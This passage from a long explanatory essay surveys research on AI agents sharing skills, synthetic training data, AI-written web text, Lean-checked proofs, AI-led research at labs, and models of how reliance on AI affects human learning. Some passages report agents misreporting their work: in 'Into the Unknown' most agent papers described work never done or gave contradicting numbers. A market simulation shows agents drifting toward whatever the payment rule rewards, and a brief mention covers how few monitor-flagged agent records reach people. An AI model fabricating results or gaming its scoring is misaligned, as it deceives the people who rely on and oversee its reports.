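*VeriSkill* (2026) describes an agent that learns to write computer-checked proofs about programs. When the researchers removed the step in which the agent revised and retested each lesson, its success rate fell from 57.3% to 36.0%.

The kind of feedback also matters. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), agents succeeded on 71.1% of tasks when a second model diagnosed the faults in their skills, 41.1% when they learned only whether they had passed, and 30.6% without skills, though most of these figures come from single runs. Criticism can help even when the correct answers aren't available. Gautam and colleagues had models diagnose and rewrite their own skills, which closed about half to two-thirds of the gap with human-written skills.

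Agents can test a note after adding it to the library instead of before. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes agents that normally save skills only from successful runs. Dropping this requirement lowered their success rate from 85.6% to 84.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents still compared runs with and without each skill, so they could discard the bad ones later.

Selection favours whatever the test rewards, as Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for pay, without knowing the rules or receiving any feedback. Mutated copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When they paid for each token they wrote and wrong answers cost nothing, accuracy fell from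 37% to 10%, because instructions that encouraged short answers also left agents less room to work through the problems.

More skills don't always help agents, just as extra paper planes didn't help the builders in Fay and colleagues' experiment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills helped less when agents had to find them in a large collection. Li and colleagues found that skills added 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but only 10 on tasks with four or more. The tasks differed in other ways, so the number of skills may not fully explain the difference.

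### Exact copies and capable readers

Even a perfectly copied note helps only an agent that can act on it. Some of the designers' notes for Liu's worlds stated every rule, but the agent still failed until the designers reworded them. In *SkillsBench*, the same human-written files raised one model's score by 25.7 points and another's by 4.1. Beginners in the flint-knapping chains had similar difficulty with finished stone tools.

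*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether newcomers could learn a language that other agents had invented. One agent saw the symptoms of an imaginary alien patient, and its partner knew the treatments. Every character used up time, so the strongest teams replaced English with codes such as "P5 L 12 g". After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the first agent. The newcomer could read up to ten rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the team had agreed what the codes meant.

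Newcomers did better when they had seen more rounds, but some languages were much easier to learn than others. The team's success rate rose from 85% with the original pair to 97% with a newcomer for one language from GPT-5.4, but fell from 94% to 55% for one from Opus 4.7. Unlike Liu's successors, newcomers could ask their partners what codes meant. They asked less often about codes made of reusable parts, and less still after seeing more rounds. Kirby's human chains also favoured languages with reusable parts.

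A weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, never developed a working language of its own under the tight limit. When it joined teams that already had one, it succeeded in some runs, though far less often than stronger newcomers. Written messages can therefore pass on a skill to a model that could not invent it, which is part of what makes human culture cumulative. However, the experiment replaced only one member of each team, and the other still knew the language and could answer questions, so it doesn't show whether a language would survive if both were replaced, or improve over many replacements.

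## Observation of frontier AI development and its sources of new knowledge

Frontier developers train their models on a mix of human text and text generated by their own models. Their public accounts of this are incomplete, and the most detailed ones come from companies that release their models' weights.

### How developers make synthetic data

Alibaba reported in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. Earlier Qwen models had written trillions of these tokens as textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, and code. Another Qwen model recovered human writing by extracting text from PDF-like documents.

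To train Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had a model rewrite reference texts in new styles, then compared each rewrite with its source to catch changes of meaning. In a trial, a model that read the original texts ten times answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while a model that read ten different rewrites once each answered 28.9%. Rewriting made the facts easier to learn without adding new ones. The comparison helps catch errors introduced by rewriting, but it can't catch mistakes that were already in the source.

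Microsoft published the full training recipe for Phi-4 in December 2024. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture, rewritten web pages 15%, filtered web pages 15%, code 20%, and books, papers and similar sources 10%. To filter practice questions, Microsoft had a model answer each one several times, then discarded those on which the answers always agreed, as too easy, and those on which they hardly agreed at all, as too hard or unclear. Synthetic exercises can teach a method but leave out most minor facts. In a trial, a model trained only on synthetic text beat an earlier Phi model at mathematics and programming but scored about 15 points lower on trivia.

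The leading closed models have no such public recipe. Vu and colleagues give examples of developers disclosing less over time. Meta listed the sources for its first Llama model, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Llama 4, it mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI named the datasets for GPT-3 but none for GPT-4. Outsiders therefore can't work out what fraction of a frontier model's training data is fresh, which models wrote the rest, or how much a verifier rejected.

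### How much new web text models write

Estimates of AI-written web text come from detectors, programs that classify text by its style. Vu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that attributed up to 40% of the content on sites such as Quora to AI. In that study, the share rose from about 2% in early 2022 to between 37% and 39% in late 2024 on Quora and Medium, but reached only 2.5% on Reddit, so the estimate depends heavily on the site.

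In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on a broader sample of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. The detector classified about half of those published from late 2024 as AI-written. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with AI. With those error rates, a measured 50% implies a true share of 48%. But people often edit AI text before they publish it. If the detector missed 30% of AI-written articles as a result, the true share would be 70%.

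Ahrefs, which makes search marketing tools, examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI text in 74% of them, but classified only 2.5% as purely AI-written. Graphite's figure is compatible with the 74% because it counts only articles that were mostly AI-written.

AI text's share of new pages differs from its share of training data because developers filter web text for quality and still have everything people wrote before 2022. Graphite also found that only about 14% of the articles appearing in Google's results were AI-generated. These estimates are more than a year old, and AI text has become harder to detect as models have improved.

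### Results that a computer can check

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes a long-standing conjecture that the work could grow almost as slowly as *n*². Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 4.

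OpenAI accompanied the 111-page paper with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Go Check Yourself, an outside group, rebuilt the 592 Lean files for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) and ran them through two separately written checkers, which both accepted them. A mistake in one checker could let a false proof through, but two different programs are unlikely to share that mistake.

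A checker tests only the statement in the file, so somebody has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. The paper also proves a limit on how quickly a circuit can decide whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI's Lean files stated this limit for a special kind of network, and Go Check Yourself had to supply the Lean proof that connects that version to ordinary circuits.

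OpenAI hadn't recognised the importance of that second result, a kind of limit that researchers had sought since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians spotted it in the published paper, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). Lean could confirm that the theorem was true, but people had to see that it mattered, and later mathematicians are unlikely to build on a theorem that nobody has noticed.

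There is so much of this work that human attention is scarce. Huang Xiaoyi (2026), in a Chinese-language article on the research benchmark PaperBenchX, reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on one day in October, some with Lean proofs. These results are new knowledge because no human text contained them. They will compound if later models or mathematicians use them to prove more.

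### Work that is harder to score

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for running the models, plus more for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

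The two agents did all the programming without help but made poor decisions about what to try. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research as they needed to. The reviewers were therefore fairly good verifiers, but the agents had no better work to submit to them.

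Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on both the experiment and the essay that cites it, so the essay adds no independent evidence.

In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers on research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Training later models on unchecked papers like these would pass on invented results in a convincing format.

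Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The task had a numerical score, so the lack of a test can't explain the failure. An agent can use a score to pick the best of its ideas, but it still has to come up with a good one. Each attempt also required a training run, whereas a model can try many steps of a proof quickly and with little compute.

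Agents do much better at engineering. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which comes from the same research project as the two rejected papers, an agent built and published a simple iPhone app. It needed human help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some passwords. But agents don't always do better at engineering, even inside the companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

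In the largest test of agents as a research community, 936 agents shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that they reviewed each other's studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents checked work reliably when they could run the code, but they produced few new ideas. In Henrich's terms, they reduced the loss in copying, but few learners surpassed their teachers.

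### How much of the research AI leads

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company proposed ways for outsiders to follow its progress.

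IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each type of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

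In February, Claude had led less than 1% of tasks. The rapid change since then may partly reflect where the threshold for "leads" was set. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all over it. The rater is also closely related to the system it rates, so both may miss the same problems. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would allow a better check.

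The figure measures who does the work, but gives little information about who checks its quality. Anthropic's safety monitoring gives a rough idea of how little of the work people may check. IT Home reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and send about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The automated systems may still be accurate.

### Who still finds things out

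Much of the information AI models have about a changing world still comes from people who observed it themselves and wrote down what they found. Le examines what happens when those people can ask an AI instead. Le's theoretical model extends Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads until it no longer leaves anyone better off.

Suppose each fact has a 5% chance of changing between one AI model and the next, and a correct answer is worth 1. Finding out a fact directly always gives the right answer, but the effort subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. Asking the AI subtracts nothing. People who ask then write what the AI told them, and developers train the next model on everything people wrote, plus some text that came straight from the AI.

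If the AI is right more than 70% of the time, people do better by asking it than by finding out for themselves, so more people ask. Fewer people then write anything new, the training text fills up with old answers, and the AI gets worse. If it is right less than 70% of the time, people go back to finding out for themselves, and the AI improves. Its accuracy therefore settles at 70%, whatever its design, and everyone's return is 0.7, the same as it would be without the AI.

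To keep accuracy at 70%, a fraction *f* of the training text must come from people who found out directly. If copying is perfect, *f* = 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.95), or 12.3%. When the AI writes 30% of the text itself, those people have to supply the 12.3% from the remaining 70%, so 17.5% of people must keep learning directly. Other assumptions raise the number:

| Assumptions | Fresh share of text | People who must learn directly |
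|---|---|---|
| AI writes none of the text directly | 12% | 12% |
| AI writes 30% | 12% | 17.5% |
| AI writes 60% | 12% | 31% |
| AI writes 30%, and each copy keeps only 90% of facts | 29% | 41% |
| AI writes 30% and always gives the majority answer | 32% | 46% |

The last row is high because a model that follows the majority keeps giving the old answer until most of the text contains the new one. The formula also assumes that people's writing covers every fact. In Le's simulation, about 37% of facts received no new human text in a given generation, so the 17.5% rises to about 28%.

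The conclusion that nobody benefits depends on the assumption that learning is equally hard for everyone. When Le let the difficulty vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, the AI settled at 81% accuracy and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84, with the gains going to the people who found learning hardest.

Making checking easy helps even more. If people can check an answer at a loss of 0.05 in payoff, and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. Some people still skip the check, but enough people check to keep the AI about 93% accurate. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile as long as it lowers the payoff by less than 0.21. A link to the exact sentence in a source could therefore help later models more than a small improvement in the current one.

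Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, reached similar conclusions with a simulated population of 1,000. The simulated AI matched the population's average knowledge, and people could consult it without penalty. Average knowledge ended up no higher than when everyone learned alone. Blocking access to the AI whenever it was less reliable than learning alone made no difference in the long run, although people used it much less. Average knowledge did rise when people could see the AI's answer and then find out for themselves if it was wrong, though it rose less when the world changed quickly.

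They also simulated an AI that learns directly from the world, which Le's model leaves out. When this AI learned with little effort and was usually right, everyone's knowledge improved substantially. When it learned often but was usually wrong, average knowledge fell unless people checked its answers. Frontier developers now do some of both. Training on proofs and working programs resembles the first case, and training on unchecked research papers would resemble the second.

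In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's ability to learn alone by 10%, so only 35% of the ability remained after ten uses. Average knowledge then settled at a lower level, even though people checked the AI's answers. Average knowledge recovered when people could also learn from each other, because those who did kept their skills and gradually outnumbered the rest.

Neither Le nor Collins and colleagues tested these predictions on real users, but some field data are relevant. In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Experienced users also posted less, so the decline wasn't limited to beginners' questions. This fits Le's account of people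 who ask instead of writing something new, but users may have kept finding things out and only stopped publishing what they found.

A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies found them in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI may not have caused the drop.

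### Whether AI reduces variety

People who all consult the same AI may also make the same choices. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add this effect to Henrich's model by assuming that AI reduces both the copying loss α and the spread β between learners. In their main example, using AI as a complement, for advice, reduces loss by 20% and spread by 5%. Using it as a substitute, to do most of the work, reduces both by 50%.

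Henrich's equation shows why the two can lead to different outcomes. These are the results for his hard skill (α = 8, β = 1) among 4,000 learners who all use AI in the same way:

| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls below the best person | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | +0.87 |
| Complement | 5.9 | +2.03 |
| Substitute | 3.7 | +0.44 |

Anyone who switches to using AI as a substitute immediately gets closer to the best person, so the habit spreads. But once everyone has switched, progress is half as fast as without AI, because fewer people do something unusually good. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, groups that used AI as a substitute led at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. Complementary use prevailed across the whole population only when people learned almost entirely from their own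 group, which gave the groups using AI this way time to pull ahead.

If using AI as a substitute halves both α and β, Henrich's threshold stays the same, and a group too small to maintain the skill would lose it half as fast. The substitution would harm groups that would otherwise have improved. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model has little quantitative support and that nobody has measured AI's long-term effect on α or β.

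Short-term evidence is mixed on whether AI makes people's work more varied or more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to each other. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that players made better moves, and more new ones, after AlphaGo's victories. Go players can test an unfamiliar move against a program to see whether it wins, but writers have no comparable way to find out whether an unusual story is good, which makes the AI's first suggestion harder to reject.

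### Does civilisation show what AI could do?

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that human civilisation already improves itself, since science produces better tools, which produce better science. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly steady even though the number of scientists had grown enormously. He judged, for example, that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Easy discoveries run out, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn. He also argued that most of a person's ability comes from the surrounding culture, so one very clever machine wouldn't get far alone. He expected AI that helps to build AI to meet the same kinds of obstacles.

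The best reply is that several of these frictions apply only to people. A new physicist needs some 25 years of upbringing and education, while a developer can copy a trained model in minutes. The copies also all start with the same knowledge, unlike the members of any research team. In three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the level of play that people had built up over centuries. Chollet's defenders can answer that Go has a perfect test of success that takes almost no effort to run, and that AI agents have their own frictions, such as the loss of knowledge when Liu's agents handed over work through short notes.

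Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, drew a more dramatic lesson from the same history in essays published in 2025. He argued that a population of learners can in principle go far beyond its starting data. Early humans had no writing, mathematics or science, and no outsider supplied them. People generated ideas, kept the ones that worked and built on them until they had nuclear reactors. Byrnes doesn't think today's language models learn this way, but he expects a different kind of AI to do so.

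People had no outside teacher, but they had constant outside tests, such as whether a spear hit its target or a harvest fed them. When the tests were weak, as with divination, beliefs lasted for thousands of years without improving. The history of science is therefore poor evidence that a lineage could improve just by reading its own output. Byrnes can accept this and still point out that an AI with a laboratory, a compiler and a proof checker would have tests too, many of them faster than a harvest.

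Chollet and Byrnes agree that knowledge can build on itself and disagree mainly about how fast. The speed depends on how much of research consists of waiting for experimental results. If experiments take up 30% of the time and AI does everything else 100 times faster, research speeds up only 3.3 times. If experiments take up 5%, it speeds up almost 17 times. A proof involves almost no waiting, while a drug may need a five-year trial.
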